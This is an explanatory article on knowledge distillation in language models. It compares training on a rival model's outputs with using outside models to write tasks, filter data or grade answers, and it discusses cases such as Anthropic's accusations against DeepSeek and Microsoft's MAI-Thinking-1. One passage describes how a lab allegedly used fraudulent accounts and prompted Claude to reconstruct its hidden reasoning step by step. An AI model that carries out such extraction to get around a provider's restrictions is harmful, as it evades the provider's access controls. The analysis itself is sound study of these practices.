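# Copying a rival AI model's outputs versus using several models to help make training data: the technical, contractual and ethical questions

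## How one model learns from another

Distillation is the practice of training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers mostly distil their own systems, to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large, expensive one. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor who has not agreed to it. A developer can train its model directly on answers that a rival's model wrote, which some people informally call "hard" distillation. It can also use outside models to help assemble its training data, by having them write exercises, clean up text, filter out poor examples and grade answers. The informal name for this is "smart" distillation. How much the two practices differ depends on what the student receives from the teacher in each case.

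### Predicting the next word

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

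To set the probabilities, the training program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. The error, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual token, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Ordinarily the passages are text that people wrote, but in distillation a teacher model supplies either the text or the probabilities that the student should match.

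### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The idea is older than chatbots. In 2006 Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that a single small model could learn what a large ensemble (a group of models that vote or average their predictions) had learned. They called this *model compression*. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis on the subject, also records the name "mimicking models" from 2014. Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, introduced the term "knowledge distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). According to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, a conference rejected their paper and Vinyals moved on to other topics. Interest returned when models grew so large that running them became expensive.

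Hinton and colleagues observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the chance it gives to a carrot. The label "BMW" alone leaves this information out, so they trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

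There was a snag. A good teacher is often so confident that the interesting probabilities are minute (one in a million against one in a billion, in their example of handwritten digits), and numbers that small barely affect the loss. Their remedy was to flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for option $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, the sum in the denominator runs over all options $j$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising $T$ shrinks the gaps between the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities.

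Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a" and only three words can follow. The teacher's raw scores are 4 for "cup", 2 for "mug" and 0 for "hat".

| Next word | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Target if only the chosen word is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 100% |
| mug | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 0% |
| hat | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

At either temperature, the student can learn that "mug" is a reasonable second choice and "hat" a poor one. The higher temperature gives these less likely words more weight in the loss. Someone who sees only the teacher's chosen word, "cup", gets the last column, in which "mug" and "hat" are equally wrong.

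For a language model the comparison takes place at every position in a text. The loss, in the form that Kim and Rush gave it for translation a year later, is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k \in V} q(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})\,\log p(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})$$

where $s$ is the prompt (for them, the sentence to translate), $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ of the answer, $t_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before it, $J$ is the length of the answer, $V$ is the vocabulary and $k$ runs through every token in it. The teacher's probability is $q$ and the student's is $p$. At each position the student pays a penalty for giving a token low probability, in proportion to how probable the teacher finds that token. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

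Suppose two students both give "cup" 80%. Student A sensibly puts 19% on "mug" and 1% on "hat", while student B puts 1% on "mug" and 19% on "hat". A's loss is 0.46 and B's is 0.76 when measured against the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1, so training pushes B to fix its mistake. If the target is only the word "cup", both have a loss of 0.22, and the example doesn't distinguish between them.

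Hinton and colleagues also added a second, smaller term that rewarded the student for predicting the true label. They multiplied the soft term by $T^2$, because its influence on the parameters otherwise shrinks as the temperature rises. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. That figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the correction by its effect on test performance, but the student had never seen a 3 and could only have learned the shape from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

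### Training on the teacher's text

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a small translation model that imitated whole sentences from a large one. Matching the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences is hopeless, since their number grows exponentially with length. They settled for a single sentence. The teacher translates each source sentence, using a search procedure that keeps several promising partial translations alive and returns the best, and the student trains on the result as if a person had written it:

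$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid s, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

The symbol $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's output, $\hat{y}_j$ is its token at position $j$, $\hat{y}_{<j}$ is everything before that token, and $|\hat{y}|$ is the output's length; $s$ and $p$ are the prompt and the student's probability, as before. The formula no longer includes the teacher's probabilities $q$. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) points out that this is the limit as the temperature over whole sentences approaches zero, where the most likely sentence has all the probability. Researchers call that a "hard target", which is different from "hard distillation" in the sense of copying a rival.

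One sentence shows only a small part of what the teacher could have written. Kim and Rush found that the output of a simple search accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's probability when translating between German and English, and 2.3% between Thai and English. Students trained on the teacher's sentences still beat students trained on its word-by-word probabilities for English to German, and did about as well for Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. A student trained on text therefore loses the information missing from the last column of the tea example at each word, but it can still perform well.

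Collecting many answers partly makes up for not seeing the teacher's probabilities. If someone gave the teacher the tea sentence a thousand times at temperature 1, where it picks words at random according to its probabilities, "mug" would appear about 117 times, and they could estimate its probability from that count. This works less well over a long answer, because two answers soon diverge and the same sequence of preceding words rarely comes up again.

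For today's chatbots, this kind of training is called supervised fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training language models, derives the equivalence in a few lines. The procedure is the same whether people or a model wrote the answers. By Lambert's figures, datasets have grown from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in Stanford Alpaca, an early public dataset from 2023, to 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3, from 2025.

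The meaning of "distillation" has broadened. Lambert distinguishes the technical sense, training a model to match the teacher's full probabilities, from the colloquial one, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in Quanta Magazine, which reported that an outsider cannot secretly distil a closed model, because distillation needs access to the model's insides, but that a student could still learn quite a bit from the teacher's answers. Learning from the answers is also distillation in the broader sense, which is now the common one.

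### Letting the student write

A weakness of both methods is that the student is trained to continue text that somebody else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's own correct solution doesn't show how to proceed from there. An older result about machines that learn by imitation shows that if the student errs at some small rate on the teacher's path, its total error can in the worst case grow with the square of the length of the task. Expert correction along the student's own path can reduce that to growth in proportion to length. Lambert treats the result as more of an analogy than a theorem for language models.

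On-policy distillation supplies that correction. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes the probability it would give each token, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In a common version, the signal for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If student B from the tea example writes "hat", which it gave 19% and the teacher gives 1.6%, the signal is about −2.5 and "hat" becomes less likely. If it writes "mug", which it gave 1% and the teacher gives 11.7%, the signal is about +2.5. Song and Zheng note, however, that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when the text so far contains an error.

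Reinforcement learning also begins with the student's own attempts, but it scores each attempt as a whole, for example by whether a program ran or the answer to a sum was right, and adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. An attempt may contain thousands of tokens but receives only one score, whereas on-policy distillation gives feedback on each token.

Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers can use a judge instead, which is a model that grades, ranks or filters what other models write. Developers call the judge a reward model when its scores drive reinforcement learning. Lambert estimates that one human preference, a person's choice between two answers, costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. A judge can influence a student a good deal even if none of the judge's own writing enters the training data.

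### What a paying customer can see

Which of these methods a developer can use depends on its access to the teacher. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so a developer can see its full probabilities and every word of its reasoning. The leading commercial models stay on their owners' computers, and customers send text through a programming interface and get text back.

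Some services also return a few probabilities. OpenAI's interface can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, each with the logarithm of its probability. Google's cloud service introduced the same maximum for its Gemini models (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands can cover most of the probability at an easy position like the one in the tea example, but they omit the many small probabilities that Hinton and colleagues found so informative.

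Even these probabilities are often unavailable. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offers an interface that accepts code written for OpenAI's, but its probability field is always empty, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to the interface. In mid-2025 Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed the settings for requesting probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers in a 2026 forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quoted an error message to the same effect from OpenAI's own service, though several later models still returned some probabilities with reasoning switched off.

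On-policy distillation is even less feasible because it needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student wrote, and OpenAI's setting covers only tokens that OpenAI's model wrote. The usual form also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, which Lambert gives as part of the reason the method thrives within a single lab's family of models.

Providers also withhold the model's reasoning. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that such a model writes before its final answer, is valuable training material because it sets out the steps to an answer as well as the answer. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest models return an empty field by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement,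 with an optional summary and no access to the original, and Google returns what it calls thought summaries. One reason Anthropic encrypts the reasoning, according to its 2026 help article *Preserved thinking*, is to prevent others from training models on it without permission.

An outsider who wants to learn from a closed model mostly copies text, which includes final answers and sometimes a summary of how the model reached them. According to Lambert, developers who want complete reasoning traces have more often used open-weight models as teachers.

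### A routine technique

AI labs routinely distil models themselves, so their disputes with each other are about permission. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (Hugging Face, 2026) collects examples from published technical reports. Google trained its small Gemma 3 models with help from a larger teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned compact models from the Qwen and Llama families on reasoning traces from its own R1, which is distillation through plain text. Alibaba's Qwen3 team had small student models write text and a large teacher model score it, and reported better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time. Several labs now also use the on-policy method to merge several in-house specialist models into one.

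A larger teacher does not guarantee a better student. Song and Zheng describe experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which the student's size and amount of training were held fixed. As the teacher got stronger, the student improved at first and then got worse. Choosing a suitable teacher is an ordinary engineering decision. Quanta Magazine lists Google, OpenAI and Amazon among the firms that offer distillation as a service, and OpenAI's interface includes a setting that stores a model's answers for use in the company's distillation product.

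## Where copying ends and assistance begins

"Hard" and "smart" distillation are informal labels, and researchers' established terms divide the field differently. Hugging Face, for instance, separates soft labels, the teacher's probabilities, from hard labels, the teacher's generated text. Neither category clearly covers a developer who pays to have a rival's model write or mark exam questions. Lambert's essay *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, comes closer to the informal distinction. It separates distillation as a "data engine" for many stages of training from distillation that transfers a particular skill, such as mathematical reasoning. But the "data engine" category includes both writing answers for the student to learn and checking answers the student wrote itself, which the informal labels are meant to separate.

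One formula makes the difference exact. Most of the training at issue lowers a loss of this form:

$$L = -\sum_{j} w_j \,\log p(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})$$

This is the loss for training on a teacher's text, with an added weight $w_j$ that sets how much each token counts. The prompt $s$ is now the task, and $y_j$ is the token at position $j$ of the text that follows it, whoever wrote that text. Supervised fine-tuning usually gives a weight of 1 to each token of the answer and 0 to those of the task, which the student reads but doesn't learn to write. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning uses a positive weight if the student's attempt scored well and a negative one if it scored badly. Removing a document from the training data is equivalent to giving all its tokens a weight of 0.

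In hard distillation, a rival's model writes the tokens $y_j$ that the student learns to reproduce. In smart distillation, outside models may write the tasks $s$, influence the weights $w_j$ or help build the software, but the tokens $y_j$ come from people, the student itself or the developer's other models.

### Six jobs for an outside model

| Job | What the outside model supplies | Label |
|---|---|---|
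| Writing answers | The tokens $y_j$ | Hard |
| Writing reasoning | The tokens $y_j$ that lead up to an answer | Hard |
| Writing tasks | The task $s$ | Smart |
| Rewriting or cleaning text | Some of the tokens $y_j$ if it writes new text, only the weights if it can do no more than delete | Either |
| Judging | The weights $w_j$ | Smart |
| Writing the pipeline's code | None of these directly | Smart |

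Reasoning has its own row because copiers want it most and providers work hardest to hide it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert, posting as natolambert, says distillation is mainly used in the stages that first teach a model to reason. He thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning text.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on a reasoning model that the company announced in June 2026, contains good examples of the other jobs. To give the model practice with office software, the engineers had language models invent more than 150 simulated systems for things like travel booking and stock control, with databases and tools, and 130,000 tasks to carry out in them. For programming practice, an agent (a model that works through a job by running commands) wrote the configuration files needed to run old versions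 of public software projects. An agent also inspected the problem statements, some of which were as vague as "fix things", and rewrote the poor ones to match the tests that would grade the solution.

Cleaning web pages called for more caution, because the model being trained would learn from the resulting text. When a language model helped extract text from a page, it could mark passages to keep or remove but couldn't add a word. This restriction makes the cleaning assistance rather than copying, since the words are still those of the page's author. If the language model had also corrected the grammar, some of the tokens $y_j$ would have been its own.

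Using models to write or supervise training data is fairly new. Lambert traces it to GPT-4, because weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 weren't reliable enough.

### How many models is a separate question

The word "smart" also suggests a blend of several models, as opposed to a clone of one. This confuses what an outside model does with how many of them there are. The two can vary independently:

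| | One outside model | Several outside models |
|---|---|---|
| Student learns to reproduce their text | A chatbot trained on one rival's answers | A chatbot trained on three rivals' answers |
| They only assist | One rival grades the student's attempts | Several models write tasks, filter and grade |

There may be good technical reasons to mix models, but mixing doesn't turn copying into assistance. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 300,000 answers, 100,000 from each of three rival models. The chatbot may not closely resemble any of them, but the developer has still copied 100,000 answers from each, and each provider has the same complaint it would have had if the other two weren't involved. A developer who uses a single rival model to grade answers written by the developer's own model hasn't copied any of the rival's answers.

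Real projects fall in the top right cell fairly often. Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects that they are "distilled from a mix of open and closed models". A project by Snorkel AI, which sells data-labelling software, is harder to place. The company combined the signals of various large language models to classify legal provisions in contracts, and describes the approach as "a kind of multi-source distillation". This looks like assistance, since the models only judged text that lawyers had written. But a classifier trained on such labels produces only labels, so the outside models' labels are its tokens $y_j$. Whether judging counts as copying therefore depends partly on what the student model is meant to do.

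### Four tests

The definitions above depend on who wrote the tokens. This target test is easy to apply, because an engineer can check the pipeline's records, but it makes errors in both directions. It can classify copying as assistance. On-policy distillation passes as assistance because the teacher only weights tokens that the student writes, yet researchers readily call it distillation. A developer could also have its own model paraphrase a rival's answers, which would keep nearly all of the content but little of the wording. The test can also classify assistance as copying, since a model that transcribes a scanned page generates every token of the result even though someone else wrote the page.

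An information test would measure how much information the student receives from the outside model, in whatever form. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a score from one to five carries at most 2.3 bits. At a rough, modest estimate of one bit per token, a 500-token answer carries 500 bits, as much as about 215 of those scores. The test fits the intuition that grading gives away less than answering, and it would cover both on-policy distillation and paraphrase.

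The number of bits a student model receives from an outside model is an imperfect measure of copying, because the information need not be about the outside model. If a grader marks 17 × 24 = 408 as correct, the student learns something about multiplication, and any competent grader would have sent the same bit. A better measure would count only what the student would have learned differently from another grader, but finding that out could mean repeating the training run. Somebody would also have to decide how many bits make a copy, since there is no natural threshold.

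A third idea is that a model that imitates its teacher can't surpass it, while one that only gets help from other models can. Microsoft AI's launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, makes a similar argument. It says capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because an imitator stays tied to its teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations.

But copying doesn't have to limit a model's performance, because a developer can copy first and improve the model afterwards. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, describes synthetic data from frontier models as an efficient way to get reasoning started, not as the main driver of Chinese labs' progress. Microsoft AI did something similar with its own models. When a long reinforcement learning run broke down, the engineers took a model from before the run and fine-tuned it on reasoning traces the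 run had produced. About a million traces were enough to match the earlier performance, and further reinforcement learning could then improve the model.

Assistance can have a ceiling too. The same engineers converted proof problems into questions with checkable answers, because proofs are hard to verify without a stronger AI judge. If a student's only grader can't tell a sound proof from a plausible but flawed one, the student gets no reward for learning the difference. Another practical drawback of the ceiling test is that nobody can apply it until training is over.

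The last test is substitution, or whether the new model replaces the provider's product. This is probably closest to what providers object to. In what Interconnects treats as a clear case, a developer trains an open-weight model on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and sells a competing service. As a test for copying, however, substitution depends on what the developer sells and hardly at all on how it trained the model. A hospital could train a small model on a million of a chatbot's summaries of medical notes and use it internally without threatening any chatbot business. A rival lab could take half the chatbot's customers after using it only as a grader, or without using it at all.

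### Claude as grader and question-writer

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distill its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and two of the uses it describes don't involve copying answers. It says DeepSeek had Claude grade work against rubrics (lists of points to look for), so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. It also says the labs aimed either to collect good responses for direct training or to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

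What happens to a grade in training? In one common method, which DeepSeek introduced and Microsoft AI adapted, the student writes a group of answers to the same task, and every token in answer $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the score for that answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of ten, their weights are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The judge's comments, if it wrote any, play no part. Even the raw scores drop out, since a harsher judge who gave 5, 3, 3 and 1 would produce exactly the same weights.

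If DeepSeek used Claude's grades in this way, it counts as assistance under the target test, because DeepSeek's model learned only from text it wrote itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether the grades were used directly in that training. DeepSeek might instead have used them to train a separate reward model of its own, in which case the grades would have been that model's target, much like the labels on the contracts.

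The questions also count as assistance if the student answers them itself and doesn't train on their text. Under the information test, each grade reveals little (how much a judge passes on over many rounds is a separate matter), and more of a question's content may come from the person who specified it than from the model that worded it. The ceiling test doesn't support Anthropic's case either, because a student can learn to solve a problem that Claude could set but not solve, as long as a program can check the answer. Only the substitution test clearly counts against DeepSeek, because its models compete with Claude, and it would do so even if people had written all the questions and done all the grading.

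These uses count as distillation because Anthropic defines the term broadly enough to cover any output, including a grade or an exam question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also draws the boundary widely, counting "eliciting and critiquing" models' reasoning among the prime targets of the practice. Oddly, because Anthropic's definition requires the teacher to be the stronger model, the same grading would stop being distillation once the student overtook Claude.

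Other parts of the alleged campaign were copying in the narrow sense. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces reasoning traces for training even though the provider hides the originals. It also prompted Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks were probably for training DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic reports a total of more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek but doesn't divide them by use, so outsiders can't tell how many were for copying and how many were for grading.

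### A model trained "without distillation"

Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models". The model has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any one token. Its initial training used 30 trillion tokens: 54.6% code, 15.8% science and engineering, 14.9% general web text, 5.4% mathematics, and the rest PDFs, books, journals and other languages. A further 3.55 trillion tokens came from the same collection. The engineers did not deliberately add model-written text to this material. They also used a detector to remove AI-written web pages and excluded Hugging Face's site, which hosts many ready-made training datasets.

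Three principles guided the work: the model should learn its capabilities instead of inheriting them, simple methods are easier to sustain, and every decision should be open to experimental test. Microsoft AI acknowledges that distillation is faster but believes intelligence acquired by imitation lacks the "steerability and robustness" needed for long runs of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning therefore began from a model with no prior exposure to reasoning traces. To get it to reason, the engineers started with a prompt that DeepSeek had published, which is ordinary scientific borrowing and not distillation by any definition. They trained three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for working with software and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. They then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers, which was distillation,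 but from the company's own models. They finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

The result was competitive in mathematics and weaker elsewhere, as these percentage scores from Microsoft AI show:

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
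| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder repairs) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

It also scored 94.5% on the 2026 AIME and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. In a blind comparison on 1,276 everyday tasks, human raters preferred it to Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%. A company with Microsoft's resources could evidently get fairly close to strong commercial models without training on their answers.

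Microsoft AI did, however, use outside models to help choose the training data for MAI-Thinking-1. It names two, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. The smaller, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, converts a document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. The engineers used these lists to find near-duplicates and kept only a few from each cluster. They also computed a list for every web page and fed it to classifiers that estimated qualities such as factual accuracy and good writing. Another model combined the estimates, and the engineers discarded the lowest-ranking 70% of general English pages.

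The larger model, Qwen3-30B, scored web pages about programming, using a prompt that the engineers had tuned on about 2,000 human labels. This and some simpler filters left about 233 billion tokens. Kili Technology's *Data Story*, a commentary from a company that sells data-labelling services, calls this code-quality judging, which is a little broad because Qwen3-30B judged web pages about code and not the much larger collection of code from GitHub. Kili still seems right that using the Qwen models doesn't contradict the claim about distillation, and that "from scratch" describes the model's weights and not the tools that prepared its data.

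Microsoft AI's claim passes the target test, because by its account Qwen wrote none of the training text. A small model that sorts documents also doesn't obviously limit how capable a far larger model trained on them can become, nor does it lose customers to that model. The information test is harder to apply. The company's own web crawl contained 73.4 billion English pages after duplicates were removed. A decision to keep 30% of them and drop 70% carries at most 0.88 bits per page, or about 65 billion bits in total. Sixteen million 500-token answers, at one bit per token, would carry only 8 billion bits. By this count, a page filter passes on eight times as much information as a very large copying operation, which can't be right. The filter applies a single fixed rule repeatedly, and its decisions mostly reflect the pages themselves and Microsoft's own classifiers. Counting bits is therefore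 a poor way to judge whole pipelines, though it works as a rough guide for single exchanges.

The comparison with Claude is more awkward, because both Qwen3-30B and Claude read text and scored it, and the scores affected what a student learned. One possible reason to call only DeepSeek's grading distillation is that Claude graded the student's own attempts, so its preferences could shape the student's behaviour directly, while Qwen only selected among pages that already existed. Another is that Qwen3-30B was presumably weaker than the model it helped to train, which would put it outside Anthropic's definition. Alibaba also publishes the Qwen models for anyone to run, while Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. This last difference has nothing to do with how the student learns, but it probably explains most of why one case led to a public accusation, while the other got only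 a brief mention in discussions of data quality.

Microsoft AI's claim is harder to check for the later stages of training. The company used models to judge answers, rewrite problem statements and invent tasks, but it mostly doesn't say which models. Four unnamed models of differing ability attempted the science and mathematics problems so that the engineers could estimate how hard each problem was. When the strongest model usually disagreed with the official answer, a judge compared the two answers with their sources hidden, and the engineers dropped the problem if the judge chose the model's answer. All of the unnamed models could be Microsoft's own. The company names OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 only as graders of benchmark results.

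Microsoft AI argues in its announcement that nobody can fully understand a model's behaviour without accounting for what shaped it. By that standard, the identity of the judges matters even if the model was never trained on their words.

### The document reader in the middle

The last hard case involves a chain of models. In an example from Interconnects, a developer uses a GPT model to build an initial batch of training data for a small model, such as olmOCR, that converts PDFs into clean text. The small model then processes a large collection of documents, and the developer trains another model, often from scratch, on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether this final model is distilled from GPT.

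If the initial batch consists of GPT's transcriptions, the small model is a hard distillation of one narrow skill. The target test doesn't work well for the final model. Every token that model learned from came out of the small model, so strictly it is a copy of a PDF converter, although the words belong to whoever wrote the documents. Whether GPT is also its teacher depends on whether "distilled from" carries over from one model to the next. If it always does, a large share of recent models are distilled from one another, because machine-written text is all over the web. If it never does, a developer could train a small model on a rival's chat answers, have it write a million more, train the final model on those and deny having copied the rival.

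Despite its faults, the information test separates these two chains well. GPT passes on habits through the PDF converter, such as how it lays out tables, whether it keeps page numbers and which smudged letters it misreads. The content comes from the documents, whereas in the chat version it comes from the rival. The final model in the PDF chain can therefore surpass GPT, because it learns from human writing, though the converter may never read a page better than the transcriptions it trained on.

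Under the substitution test, the small transcription model replaces one of GPT's services outright, whether or not the final model is a chatbot that competes with GPT. Suppose GPT transcribes 100,000 pages and the small model then transcribes 100 million. GPT's provider has lost the chance to sell transcription of those later pages.

MAI-Thinking-1's training data went through a similar chain. Microsoft AI processed 620 million PDFs with Azure Document Intelligence, Microsoft's own text-recognition service, and got about 3.65 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. For the textbooks and papers behind its science problems, it used text-recognition services or an unnamed vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The company treats the results as human writing extracted by a machine. If transcription counts as copying, however, MAI-Thinking-1 learned from a good deal of other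 models' output, even though it was built expressly to avoid doing so.

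## What a model gains and inherits from copied outputs

A model trained on another model's text soon writes like it. Whether it also becomes more capable depends on what the text contains and how good the model already was. In 2023, models trained on ordinary chatbot answers picked up ChatGPT's style but very little of its ability. Since 2025, training on long reasoning traces has multiplied the scores of small open-weight models on some tests of mathematics and programming.

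### The first imitations of ChatGPT

Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Similar projects soon followed, including Vicuna, which reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality by its developers' estimate. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. They hardly needed to query ChatGPT because users had already posted so many of its answers online. Their collection included about 50,000 shared dialogues, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

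About 70 paid raters then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same training made the students worse. These are the percentages they answered correctly:

| Base model | Before training | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 examples in the style of the test |
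|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31.

The student models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's outputs. The most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student's explanation of a reinforcement learning technique had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was wrong throughout.

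Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, which uses roughly a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use what it knows. A larger base model improved the scores, but more ChatGPT text did not. The exception is in the last column of the table, where copying one narrow skill closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT with only 6,000 examples.

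### What changed with reasoning traces

The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces learned from much richer text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they trained on 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 9.3%. But on GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge of science, GPT-4o scored 49.9% and the smaller model 33.8%.

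DeepSeek also compared copying with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the same base fine-tuned on R1's traces scored 72.6%. The fine-tuned model also scored 17 points higher on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond.

Academic researchers have since worked out what makes such data effective. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, each varying one step of the pipeline, such as the source of the questions or the choice of teacher. They used the best recipe to generate the 1.2 million examples of OpenThoughts 3 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did the same for agents, whose traces record the commands they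 ran as well as their reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 of these traces.

| Student | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of 12 reasoning tests | 24.0 | 55.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Average of 7 agent tests | 22.8 | 44.8 |
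| | SWE-Bench Verified | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| | Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9 | 32.4 |

These gains are far larger than anything Gudibande and colleagues saw from broad imitation, but traces aren't the only reason. OpenThoughts 3 has more than 60 times as many tokens as the 2023 experiments used, and Qwen2.5 was a much stronger base than LLaMA. The gains are also uneven, as the 7B student didn't improve at all on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

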